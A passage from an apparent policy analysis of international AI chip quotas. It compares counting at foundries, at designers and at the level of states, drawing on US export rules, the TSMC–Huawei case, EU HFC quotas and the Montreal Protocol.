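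But the 86 per cent includes chips that an accelerator quota would leave out. Nvidia's Vera processor and NVLink 6 switch chip use the 3-nanometre process and go into the same racks as its Rubin GPUs, so inspectors would have to determine which Nvidia wafers count towards the quota. The mix will change again because phone chips and some AI dies, including the compute dies of AMD's MI400, are moving to TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

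Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphone chips will use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. If a foundry used 5 per cent of these, or about 22,000 wafers, for AI chips but labelled them as smartphone chips, it would produce roughly 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7 chips, provided the memory and packaging were available.

Die size is the most obvious clue to what kind of chip a wafer holds. A wafer fits about 60 of the largest AI dies, which cover about 8 square centimetres each, or several hundred phone processors, which cover about 1. Anyone could tell the two wafers apart by looking. Large computer chips are harder to distinguish from AI chips. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, more than the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Size is also a weaker clue when an accelerator is built from several smaller dies, as AMD's are, and other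 designers might switch to smaller dies if a quota gave them a reason to.

Photomasks would be a better guide. These are the patterned plates that carry a circuit into the lithography machine, and every design needs its own set. If inspectors registered each set and recorded which batches used it, a foundry that wanted to pass off an AI wafer as a phone wafer would have to misdescribe the design from the start, rather than just change the log. Scher and Thiergart propose a check that could catch this, although its purpose is to confirm that chips contain any control mechanisms an agreement requires. A few experts from each country would examine the designs, then test a small random sample of finished chips. They could also measure a chip's TPP.

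### Counting wafers, dies or packages

Suppose TSMC starts 10,000 wafers of a large AI die, with 60 dies on each, for a total of 600,000. Some will have defects. TSMC has 360,000 dies to sell if 60 per cent work, and 480,000 if 80 per cent do. An inspector who counted only wafers could therefore be wrong by 120,000 chips, a third of the lower figure. The range could be wider, since Epoch AI puts yields for advanced dies at 50 to 85 per cent, with lower yields for larger dies.

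A quota in wafers would avoid the problem of yield, but it would let chip output rise whenever yields improved. If the quota is meant to limit chips, someone has to count the working chips made from the wafers.

Packaging is a good place to count dies. If the true yield is 80 per cent, inspectors would see 480,000 dies arrive at the packaging plant and would no longer need to estimate the yield of the wafers. Some packages will fail, but Epoch AI puts the yield of mature CoWoS at 95 to 99 per cent, so with one die in each package the plant would turn out between 456,000 and 475,200 chips. That reduces the uncertainty from 120,000 chips to about 19,000, and counting the finished packages would remove most of the rest. Nvidia's Blackwell chips hold two large dies each, so the same dies would make half as many chips. Blackwell also uses a newer form of CoWoS with a somewhat lower yield.

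| What inspectors count | What they must estimate | Range for 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | Die yield and packaging yield | 342,000 to 475,200 chips |
| Dies entering packaging (480,000) | Packaging yield | 456,000 to 475,200 chips |
| Finished packages | Nothing, if every package passes the inspectors | The number they count |

Epoch AI assumes that a die enters Nvidia's inventory when Nvidia receives it from TSMC, before packaging starts. If so, a quota that counted only packaged chips would make TSMC answerable for what happened to goods it had already sold. Unpackaged dies could also pile up uncounted. Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of unfinished goods in January 2026, and Epoch AI guesses that about 30 per cent of the unfinished AI chips hadn't yet reached packaging. That is ordinary stock for a company of Nvidia's size, but a state that wanted to be ready to leave the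 agreement might want a stockpile of finished dies. Inspectors would therefore need to count dies as they left the wafer plant, even if the quota applied only to packaged chips.

### When another company does the packaging

TSMC doesn't package every chip it makes. Outside packaging and testing companies (OSATs) can do the work instead. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are two of the largest. According to Chiam and colleagues, both have taken on CoWoS work, and Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 chips for China. Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs are starting to use a rival packaging method from Intel.

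If TSMC sent 100,000 of the 480,000 working dies to Amkor, its own packaging lines would receive 380,000. An inspector who watched only those lines might conclude that 63 per cent of the dies had worked. That yield is believable, so the inspector could not tell outside packaging from a mediocre year at the wafer plant.

To prevent this, inspectors would have to follow dies from one company to another, and ASE and Amkor would have to admit the inspectors even though neither company held a quota. TSMC's expansion raises a similar problem within a single company. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC is moving some steps of the 3-nanometre process to other plants to free up capacity, so a wafer may begin in one building and finish in another. The number of wafers started at a single plant therefore wouldn't match the number finished there.

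### How feasible is inspection?

Scher and Thiergart rate several measures of this kind by feasibility and by the time that it would take to design and introduce them.

| Measure | What it involves | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain registry | Companies register their key production facilities with a central verifier | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and continuous monitoring of plants | Inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees and audits of inventory | High | Under 1 year |
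| Chain of custody | Companies document every transfer and storage of components | Medium | 1 to 3 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means that some innovation is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably do it in a year. All the ratings assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

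Chain of custody has the lowest rating of the three, and a foundry quota would depend heavily on it whenever dies went to an outside packaging company. Scher and Thiergart also focused mainly on locating chips. Their inspectors would look for unauthorised production and check that a plant had the capacity it claimed, which requires less precision than enforcing a numerical cap. Under a cap of 10 million chips, a counting error of 4 per cent would be 400,000 chips.

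Barnett and colleagues rate plant inspections only "medium", even though Scher is an author of both papers. The ratings don't quite contradict each other, because the papers use different scales. For Barnett and colleagues, "medium" means that a measure would take significant effort to put into practice, which can be true even if the world already knows how to do it. They rate verifying that a plant has shut down "high", because satellite images and electricity use would reveal activity. This makes a complete halt to production easier to verify than a quota, since a running plant would violate the halt but could still be within its quota.

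#### Trade secrets

Foundries would have commercial reasons to object to inspections. TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another, and none of them wants its designs or order volumes to reach a rival. TSMC also doesn't disclose its die yields.

The counts would reveal some of these secrets. Anyone who knows that a plant started 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and later sent 480,000 working dies to packaging, can calculate that its yield was 80 percent. Inspectors could avoid learning the yield by counting at only one stage, but then they couldn't compare counts between stages to detect false figures.

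So an inspectorate would have to know the yields and keep them secret from the governments that sent its staff. China's leading foundry, SMIC, could learn a good deal from TSMC's production data, and Washington would like to know SMIC's yields to judge how well its export controls are working. Scher and Thiergart accept that experts who examine chip designs would need strong information security. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically feasible today to track every new AI chip, but they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so their conclusion doesn't cover whether TSMC's customers or Taiwan's government would let the inspectors in.

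Counting packages should meet less resistance than inspecting wafer plants, because it wouldn't reveal how TSMC makes the chips. It would reveal how many chips each designer gets, but analysts already estimate that from company accounts.

### Why and how a foundry might exceed its quota

A foundry that underreported its output would usually do so for money. In the earlier example with a cap of 10 million chips, a foundry that held the quota earned $15,000 above its cost on every chip. At that rate, 120,000 unreported chips would earn it $1.8 billion above cost. A government might also press its own foundry to produce more, or choose not to inspect it closely.

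Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret plant for frontier AI chips, because the plants are too large and complex. A foundry would therefore have to cheat in a declared plant. It could record AI wafers as something else, understate its yield and hide the extra dies, or send some dies to a packaging company that the inspectors don't visit. A foundry would gain little from this on its own, because the extra dies need memory and a buyer, so a comparison with the records of memory makers and chip sales could expose them. Many employees would also have to keep quiet, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective.

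An understated yield might be the hardest false report to disprove from inside the plant, because yields vary. Inspectors could check it against the yields of other chips made on the same line. The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on a wafer at random, so that a die of area A works with probability e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre. If a foundry reports a yield of 60 per cent for an AI die of 8 square centimetres, D should be about 0.064, and a phone chip of 1 square centimetre on the same line should have a yield of about 94 per cent. If the AI die's yield is really 80 per cent, D is about 0.028 and the phone chip's yield should be about 97 per cent.

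An inspector could thus check the foundry's claims about AI dies against its phone chips, but a dispute over 120,000 chips would depend on a difference of three percentage points. Real dies also differ from the model. Designers build in spare circuits and sell dies with some faulty parts switched off, so whether a die "works" depends on what the designer will accept. The check might catch a large lie, but I doubt it would catch a small one.

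### TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

A foundry can also break a limit unknowingly if a customer misleads it about a chip. Something like this seems to have happened to TSMC under US export rules, which since 2020 have required it to get a licence before making chips for Huawei.

In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that studies chips by taking them apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company (The Japan Times, 2025). Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025).

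Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the Sophgo design over several years (heise online, *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*). A year after the first discovery, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in samples of Huawei's later Ascend 910C, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025).

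In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). No settlement appears to have become public since.

A front company could evade a foundry quota less easily than an export ban, because a die counts against TSMC's quota whoever orders it, as long as TSMC records it as an AI die. But a count at TSMC's packaging lines would probably have missed these dies, which ended up in Huawei's packages beside other companies' memory. TechInsights, an outside firm, discovered them only because it could get hold of a finished processor, and it could not have opened a chip that never left a secret data centre.

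### The US rule on foundry checks

On 15 January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by announcing a rule that makes foundries and packaging companies check their customers (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025).

Under the rule, when a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. "Advanced" here covers the 16- and 14-nanometre generations onward, which includes many ordinary chips. The exporter can overcome the presumption with a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS recognises, an approved packaging company, or the foundry if it packages the chip itself.

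One test in the foundry due diligence rule is a chip's number of transistors. The threshold is 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains HBM, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS by Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas. Foundries must also vet their design customers and report on them to BIS. Companies headquartered in China can't become recognised designers, so they depend on approved packaging companies outside China to vouch for their chips.

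Until 13 April 2026, a designer in Taiwan or a close US ally could count as "authorised" without applying for full approval. Since then it has had to apply, and its authorised status runs out 180 days later unless BIS has approved it. A designer that applied on 13 April would have lost the status on 10 October without that approval.

Foundry checks were still disrupting trade in late November 2026. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes an interim BIS rule under which foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge a chip's performance. TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers as a result, and the controls threatened supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Morales calls the controls new, but the 16-nanometre threshold and the demand for proof date from January 2025.

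Lin and Harithas think the 2025 rule greatly reduces the risk that a designer will misdescribe a chip. They are less sure that BIS has the capacity to enforce it, because much of the system relies on companies' own reports. An international inspectorate would face the same problem if it accepted foundries' declarations without checking them.

A foundry quota could use the export rule's presumption and count every advanced die as an AI die unless the foundry showed otherwise. Under the export rule, a chip with inadequate paperwork cannot ship, which is hard on a company that makes television chips. Under a quota, a foundry such as TSMC could still ship the chip but would use up part of its allowance, so it would have its own reason to find out what its customers had designed.

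## How would quotas on chip designers work, and who would count as one?

A quota on chip designers would limit how many AI chips each design company could order in a year, whichever foundry made them. Foundries would still supply much of the evidence, but inspectors would also have to identify the company behind each order, which is easy for an Nvidia GPU and much harder for a Google TPU.

### A year under a designer quota

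Suppose a designer receives an allowance of 8 billion TPP for the year, enough for 500,000 chips as fast as an H100. It registers each of its AI designs with the inspectorate, and a laboratory tests samples to confirm the TPP. If its newest chip has a TPP of 40,000, the designer can have 200,000 made. A delivery of 30,000 in March would use 1.2 billion TPP and leave 6.8 billion.

The foundry would check that the designer had enough allowance left before starting a batch. At the end of the year, inspectors would compare the designer's account with the records of the foundries and packaging companies. A designer that used up its allowance in October would have to wait until January, or buy more from another designer if the agreement allowed trade.

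### Orders, deliveries or sales

The agreement would have to specify when a chip uses up a designer's allowance, which could be when the designer orders, receives or sells it.

The designer and the foundry both keep records of an order, so both would have to falsify them to hide it. But orders can change after they are placed. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that Nvidia had about 250,000 H200 chips made for Chinese customers by early March 2026. Nvidia then reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, and gave the capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. Later that month its chief executive said H200 production would start again. If orders used up allowance, Nvidia would have needed a refund and then a second deduction, each at a different TPP. Designers also order wafers before anybody knows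 the yield, so the inspectorate would have to correct the figure later even if the order stayed the same.

Deliveries are easier to verify, because an inspector can compare what the packaging company sent out with what the designer took in. Nvidia's published accounts would not be enough for this. They give the production cost of its total stock, $21.4 billion in January 2026, rather than a number of chips, and that total includes products other than AI chips. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes that data-centre GPUs make up 70 to 80 per cent of the stock and divides by an estimated cost per chip. An inspector would need the stock ledgers from which Nvidia compiles the accounts.

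Sales leave the best paper trail, with an invoice, a payment and a customer who can confirm both. However, a quota that counted only sales would leave out unsold chips. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and none of them would have used any quota. A country that planned to leave the agreement could legally let its designers build up such a stock.

| When allowance is used | Main records | What goes wrong |
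|---|---|---|
| Order | The designer's purchase orders and the foundry's order book | Orders change, and the yield is still unknown |
| Delivery of finished chips | The packaging company's dispatch records and the designer's stock ledger | Dies can pile up before packaging |
| Sale | Invoices, payments and customers' records | Unsold stock and chips for the designer's own use don't count |

Delivery of finished chips looks like the best choice, with a separate count of loose dies to prevent a stockpile at the earlier stage.

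### Who designs a TPU?

Google has long developed its TPUs with Broadcom and more recently has also worked with Taiwan's MediaTek. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, develops Trainium with support from Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip. These partners often deal with the foundry. When Google wanted more packaging capacity in late 2025, it asked TSMC through Broadcom. According to IFP, TSMC reportedly couldn't supply all of it.

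Epoch AI counts the components in TPUs as Google's and those in Trainium chips as Amazon's. It does so because Google and Amazon design the chips, and because the chips are built for and used in their data centres. A quota agreement could adopt the same rule.

| The quota holder is the company that | Google's TPU | Amazon's Trainium | Nvidia's GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceived the chip | Google | Amazon | Nvidia |
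| Placed the order with the foundry | Broadcom or MediaTek | Marvell or Alchip, where they order | Nvidia |
| Installs the chip | Google or its customer | Amazon | Nvidia's customers |

The company that placed the order is the easiest to identify because it is named in the foundry's order book. But Broadcom works for several AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its allowance would have to cover all of them. Google's growth would depend on how Broadcom divided the allowance among its clients. Google could also get more chips by moving work from Broadcom to MediaTek, if MediaTek had allowance to spare, so the quota would no longer limit any particular designer.

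If chips counted against the company that installs them, Nvidia would have no quota and each of its many customers would need one. The quotas would then limit data-centre owners, and inspectors would have far more companies to audit.

The company that conceived the chip is the natural quota holder, but contracts can obscure who that is. Google and Broadcom could rewrite theirs so that Broadcom owned the next TPU design and Google merely bought the chips. The quota agreement would need a test that is harder to get around with paperwork. The test could be whose consent the foundry needs before it makes another batch. If Broadcom can't sell the chip to Microsoft without Google's permission, the chip would count against Google's quota.

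Epoch AI's two reasons usually point to the same company, but they point to different ones when Google's chips go to somebody else. In December 2025 Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of server racks built around TPUs. Google designed those chips, Broadcom sold them, and Anthropic was to use them. If the designer holds the quota, the chips count against Google's allowance and leave less for Google's own data centres. If the user holds it, Anthropic needs an allowance even though it didn't design the chips.

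The agreement could also count every AI chip by default against the company that ordered it, until that company named the designer and the designer agreed to have the chip counted against its own quota. Broadcom would then have a good reason to name Google. A front company could still pose as the designer, as Sophgo apparently did for Huawei, so foundries would need to check their customers as they do under US export rules.

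### Chips that are never sold

Sales figures are a poor measure of in-house accelerators. Microsoft, for example, rents out computing power, and its revenue doesn't show how many of its own chips it used to provide it.

Stock records are also less useful for Google and Amazon than for Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold the stocks of finished chips. Epoch AI could use Nvidia's and AMD's balance sheets to estimate what they had made but not yet sold, but for Google and Amazon it had to extrapolate from their 2025 production. That is reasonable for a research group, but an inspectorate could hardly fine Google based on an extrapolation.

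The best substitute for a sales record is the partner's invoice. Broadcom has to charge Google for the TPUs it supplies, and an inspector could compare those invoices with TSMC's output. If Google dealt with TSMC directly, as a designer with enough engineers can, only TSMC's invoices would be left.

The agreement also needs to define "delivery" carefully, because finished TPUs may go straight to the company that builds the servers. Google might then truthfully say it had received no chips, only servers. The agreement could avoid this by counting a chip when it leaves the packaging plant, whether it goes to the designer or to anyone acting for it.

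### How many holders?

Four designers use most of the world's advanced packaging and HBM, but a designer quota could need many more holders. Epoch AI names seven other designers not included in its data: Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Groq, SambaNova, Huawei and Cambricon. At least eight more companies have AI chips on sale or in development.

| Main business | Designers in Epoch AI's data | Designers it names but leaves out | Some others |
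|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Nvidia, AMD | Groq, SambaNova | Intel, Qualcomm, Cerebras |
| Cloud services, AI or cars | Google, Amazon | Microsoft, Meta, Tesla | OpenAI |
| Chinese companies | None | Huawei, Cambricon | Alibaba, Baidu, Moore Threads, MetaX |

That makes 19, and the list is incomplete. Under a foundry quota, OpenAI's decision to design a chip would not add a quota holder, because TSMC or another foundry would make the chip within its own quota. Under a designer quota, OpenAI would need an allowance, which would have to come from existing holders or a reserve.

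The agreement could exempt small designers, but a large one could then divide its orders among several small companies, including ones it didn't own. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder without buying the company. If Groq kept a separate allowance, the two companies could agree to use it for a chip that Nvidia wanted.

### What happened when the EU gave quotas to newcomers

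The European Union had a similar problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that strongly warm the climate and are used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Its quota system limits the amount of HFCs that companies can put on the EU market each year, and the European Commission says the limit will fall to zero by 2050. Producers and importers hold the quotas. From 2015, most of the quota went to companies based on their past sales, and the EU kept a reserve for new entrants.

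ECOS, a campaign group that works on environmental standards, says in *Strengthening the F Gas Regulation* (2020) that thousands of companies obtained free quota from the reserve. They only had to declare that they intended to sell HFCs, and they could then sell the quota at a profit. ECOS valued it at €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, the EU's unit for measuring the gases' effect on the climate.

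Some of the newcomers were linked to established companies. ECOS reports that Daikin, a large Japanese maker of air conditioners, listed 29 new entrants across Europe between 2015 and 2017. ECOS was campaigning for quota fees, and this single example doesn't show how common the practice was. But dividing a reserve equally among applicants does give companies an incentive to create more of them. Suppose a chip agreement reserves a million chips for new designers and divides them equally among 40 applicants, so each gets 25,000. If one applicant sets up ten more companies that also apply, there are 50 applicants and each gets 20,000. That applicant and its ten new companies together get 220,000 chips, almost nine times its original share.

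The world total doesn't change, because the reserve is fixed. But genuine newcomers lose a fifth of their share, and inspectors have to audit ten more accounts.

The EU put some limits on companies that exist only on paper. Since 2017, importers of air conditioners have needed quota for the gas inside the machines, and they can get that quota from an existing holder. A holder that is a new entrant has to prove that it also supplied the gas. A chip agreement could similarly let new designers transfer quota only with chips of their own design.

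A reform in 2024 made it harder to become a quota holder. Producers and importers now need three consecutive years of experience in trading chemicals or servicing equipment such as air conditioners, according to ChemLinked's *EU Unveils New F-Gases Regulation*. They must show the Commission evidence if it asks. They also pay €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to WiseTech Academy's *EU strengthens controls of fluorinated gases in international trade operations*. If quota is still worth the €10 a tonne that ECOS assumed, a holder makes €7 a tonne after the fee, so registering is still profitable.

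Requiring three years' experience would be a poor test for chip designers, because it would exclude real start-ups while an established company could easily pass it using an old subsidiary. A finished design would be better evidence, since an advanced AI chip takes years of engineering and a set of photomasks costs millions of dollars. Fake chip designers should therefore be rarer than fake gas importers. But at the $15,000 per chip in the earlier example, a quota of 10,000 chips would be worth $150 million, which could still make faking worthwhile. The agreement should probably treat all companies under common control as one holder, and consider licences and shared staff as well as shareholdings when judging control.

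### Chips or computing power

A limit on the number of chips would give designers a strong incentive to make each one more powerful. Suppose an ordinary AI chip costs $25,000 to design and make, and one with twice the computing power costs $50,000. If a quota for one chip is worth $15,000, the ordinary chip costs $40,000 with its quota and the more powerful one costs $65,000, or $32,500 for the same computing power as the ordinary chip. Buyers would prefer the more powerful chip. If every designer switched to it, the world's output of computing power would double under the same cap.

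Something similar happened when Japan agreed in 1981 to limit the number of cars it exported to the United States. The economist Robert Feenstra found that Japanese manufacturers sent larger and better-equipped cars, and that this accounted for much of the rise in their average price.

Designers could make a large shift of this kind with current AI chips. IFP estimates that the memory for 100,000 H200s could go into about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which would have 1.7 times the total processing performance (TPP). A designer that made this switch would use about a quarter less of a quota measured in chips, but 70 per cent more of one measured in TPP.

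It isn't always clear what counts as one chip, either. Nvidia's Rubin package contains two large dies. In 2025 Nvidia called a rack with 72 of these packages "NVL144", counting each die as a GPU, but by early 2026 it counted each package as one GPU and called the same rack "NVL72". Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole wafer.

A quota measured in TPP removes the reward for larger chips, but the agreement would still need a lower limit, or every laptop processor would use up quota. Designers would then have a reason to keep chips just below that limit. Suppose chips with a TPP under 4,800 are exempt and cost $8,000 each. A buyer would need about 3.3 of them to match an H100, at a total cost of roughly $26,700, compared with $40,000 for the H100 and its quota. The smaller chips would be the cheaper option unless they cost more than about $12,000 each. They would also need extra networking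 and electricity, which might cancel out the savings for training but perhaps not for running models.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit US export limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which was as fast as its A100 but had slower connections, and later did the same with the H800. A year later the US government dropped the connection test and tightened the limits on computing. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but faster memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the H20 as the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy before the H200. AMD's MI308 also fits under the performance limits, according to *Congress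 wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* (Tom's Hardware).

TPP doesn't count memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running large models. A designer with a quota in TPP could make seven H20s for every H100 it gave up. The agreement could count memory as well, but designers could then optimise their chips for the combined formula.

### The H200 export rule

One existing US rule ties a volume limit to a designer's own sales. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in January as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It covers chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and were already on sale in the United States. BIS used to refuse nearly all applications to export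 such chips to China but now considers them case by case.

The exporter must show that the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau will be no more than half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. The calculation covers the period from the product's first US sale to the date of the application. The introduction to the rule states the limit as a share of shipments, not TPP, but the two are equivalent if every unit of a product has the same TPP.

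The ratio removes the incentive to design another H20 for this route, because a chip made only for China has no US sales and so would have an export quota of zero. The cap rises with US sales, so if Nvidia sold another 100,000 H200s in the United States, it could export 50,000 more.

Only Nvidia knows exactly how large its limit is. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and that 85 per cent had gone to US customers, which gives a limit of 850,000. An error of five percentage points in the US share would change the limit by 50,000 chips. IFP estimated a limit of between 787,000 and one million. Applicants must report to BIS how many units they have shipped to US customers, but BIS still has to establish whether the customers used them in the United States.

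#### Laboratory tests

An independent laboratory has to check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory can test a sample it chooses from each batch, and it confirms the TPP, memory and connection speeds listed in the application. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. The exporter also has to explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch.

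A designer quota measured in TPP could use almost the same procedure to stop a company from understating a chip's speed. Choosing the laboratories would be harder, since China would be unlikely to accept a rule that only American ones could do the tests. The H200 rule also sends the chips from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them. An international scheme could instead test chips near the packaging plant.

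Other conditions are harder to check. Exporters must certify that production for China won't take foundry capacity from US customers, but IFP points out that the rule gives no method for deciding this. CNAS doubts that anyone could credibly make that promise while TSMC and the memory makers are sold out. Limits on who uses the chips are also hard to check, because a Chinese company can pass the chips on or rent out remote access to them.

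#### What BIS approved

In November 2026 Congress published licensing records that are normally confidential. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia and AMD.

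The largest approvals were for 75,000 chips, which *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports as the limit for each buyer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives a limit of up to 100,000. Whichever figure is right, the limit doesn't seem to have applied to whole corporate groups. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips…* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent and 75,000 AMD chips for a company that Tencent wholly owns. ByteDance and a company it wholly owns got the same amounts. BIS may have meant to set a separate limit for each supplier, but a group could use subsidiaries to multiply its quota.

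AMD's approvals are also surprisingly large. The four AMD licences that EconoTimes lists total 300,000 chips, but CNAS estimated that AMD's US sales would allow it to export the equivalent of only about 40,000 H200s. CNAS may have underestimated AMD's sales, or the licences may include other AMD models. BIS may also have approved more than the ratio allows, expecting that many of the chips would never ship. CNAS had warned in January that the government could approve exports above the limit whenever it chose.

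#### What reached China

For months almost no H200 chips shipped to China, mainly because Beijing held up the imports. In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that "very few" had shipped, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences came in August, and James says most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

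AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 per chip, the price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, that would be about 89,000 H200s. According to reporting from the same month, around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

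| What is counted | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Applications, Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million |
| Approvals, Nvidia and AMD | 879,000 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| Nvidia's sales in one quarter, at $27,000 each | About 89,000 |
| H200s received by several large buyers | About 10,000 each |

A quota that counted approvals would have been mostly used up by May, while one that counted arrivals in mainland China would still have been almost unused in November. A production cap would have to count the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because they had already been made. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast.

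## How would quotas on states work, and would governments enforce them?

Under a state quota, each government would divide a national share among its companies. Quotas on foundries or chip designers would need national laws as well, because a treaty is an agreement between states. If the treaty gave Nvidia a quota, Congress would probably have to pass a law before the government could punish Nvidia for exceeding it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally even though American courts can't enforce it.

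### From a national share to a company's licence

Suppose a country receives a share of 6 million chips for the year. Its parliament makes it an offence to produce AI chips without a licence, and a ministry issues licences for no more than 6 million. Companies report their output to the ministry, which audits them and sends one national total to the treaty body. If the total is 6.3 million, the country is responsible for the extra 300,000, whichever company made them. The treaty could deduct them from the next year's share, or allow other members to restrict trade with the country until it complied.

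The simplest way to divide the share is by past output. A company that made 4 million of the country's 5 million chips in an earlier year would get 80 per cent of the quota, or 4.8 million. A new company would get nothing unless the ministry kept a reserve. If companies guessed which year would count, they would have a reason to produce as much as possible that year.

An auction lets new companies in, though the richest bidders could buy most of the quota. At $15,000 per permit, the value in the earlier example, selling 6 million permits would raise $90 billion. A ministry could also allocate permits at its own discretion, for example by giving more to companies with strong safety practices. Companies would then lobby the ministry, and other countries would struggle to tell whether it was rewarding safety or its favourites.

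If the ministry doesn't divide the share, the licences go to whoever applies first. The United States planned to do this with AI chip exports in 2025, and the chip industry objected strongly.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-documented treaty with national production limits is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has joined. It covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. The original text limited industrialised countries to their 1986 levels of CFCs and would have halved those levels by the end of the 1990s. Governments later agreed to end nearly all CFC production in those countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

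The protocol multiplies each chemical's weight by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the damage it does compared with the same weight of CFC-11. A tonne of halon-1301, a firefighting gas, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. A chip quota in total processing performance (TPP) would weight chips by computing speed in much the same way.

Each country has a limit on production and a separate limit on consumption, which the protocol defines with a formula:

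consumption = production + imports − exports

A country with only a production limit could import as much as it liked from producers outside the treaty, while one with only a consumption limit could produce any amount for export. Chemicals that a country destroys, or uses up entirely in making other chemicals, don't count as production.

The same formula would work for AI chips. In a hypothetical year, the world makes 10 million chips, most of them in Taiwan, and Mexican factories build many of them into servers for American data centres.

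| Millions of chips | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 8.0 | 0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Mexico | 0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| United States | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Other countries | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| World | 10.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

World consumption equals world production because every import is another country's export. If the two totals differed, inspectors would know that somebody's figures were wrong. World imports total 12.5 million because some chips cross two borders and are counted twice. A limit on imports without subtracting exports would therefore count 4 million chips against Mexico's quota, although Mexico keeps only 100,000.

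The formula also settles which country a chip counts against, otherwise one of the harder questions about a state quota. A chip would count once against the country that made it and once against the country that kept it. But the agreement would still have to define which stage of manufacturing counts as "production". TSMC makes wafers in Arizona and has sent many of them to Taiwan for packaging, so either place could claim to have made the chips, or deny it.

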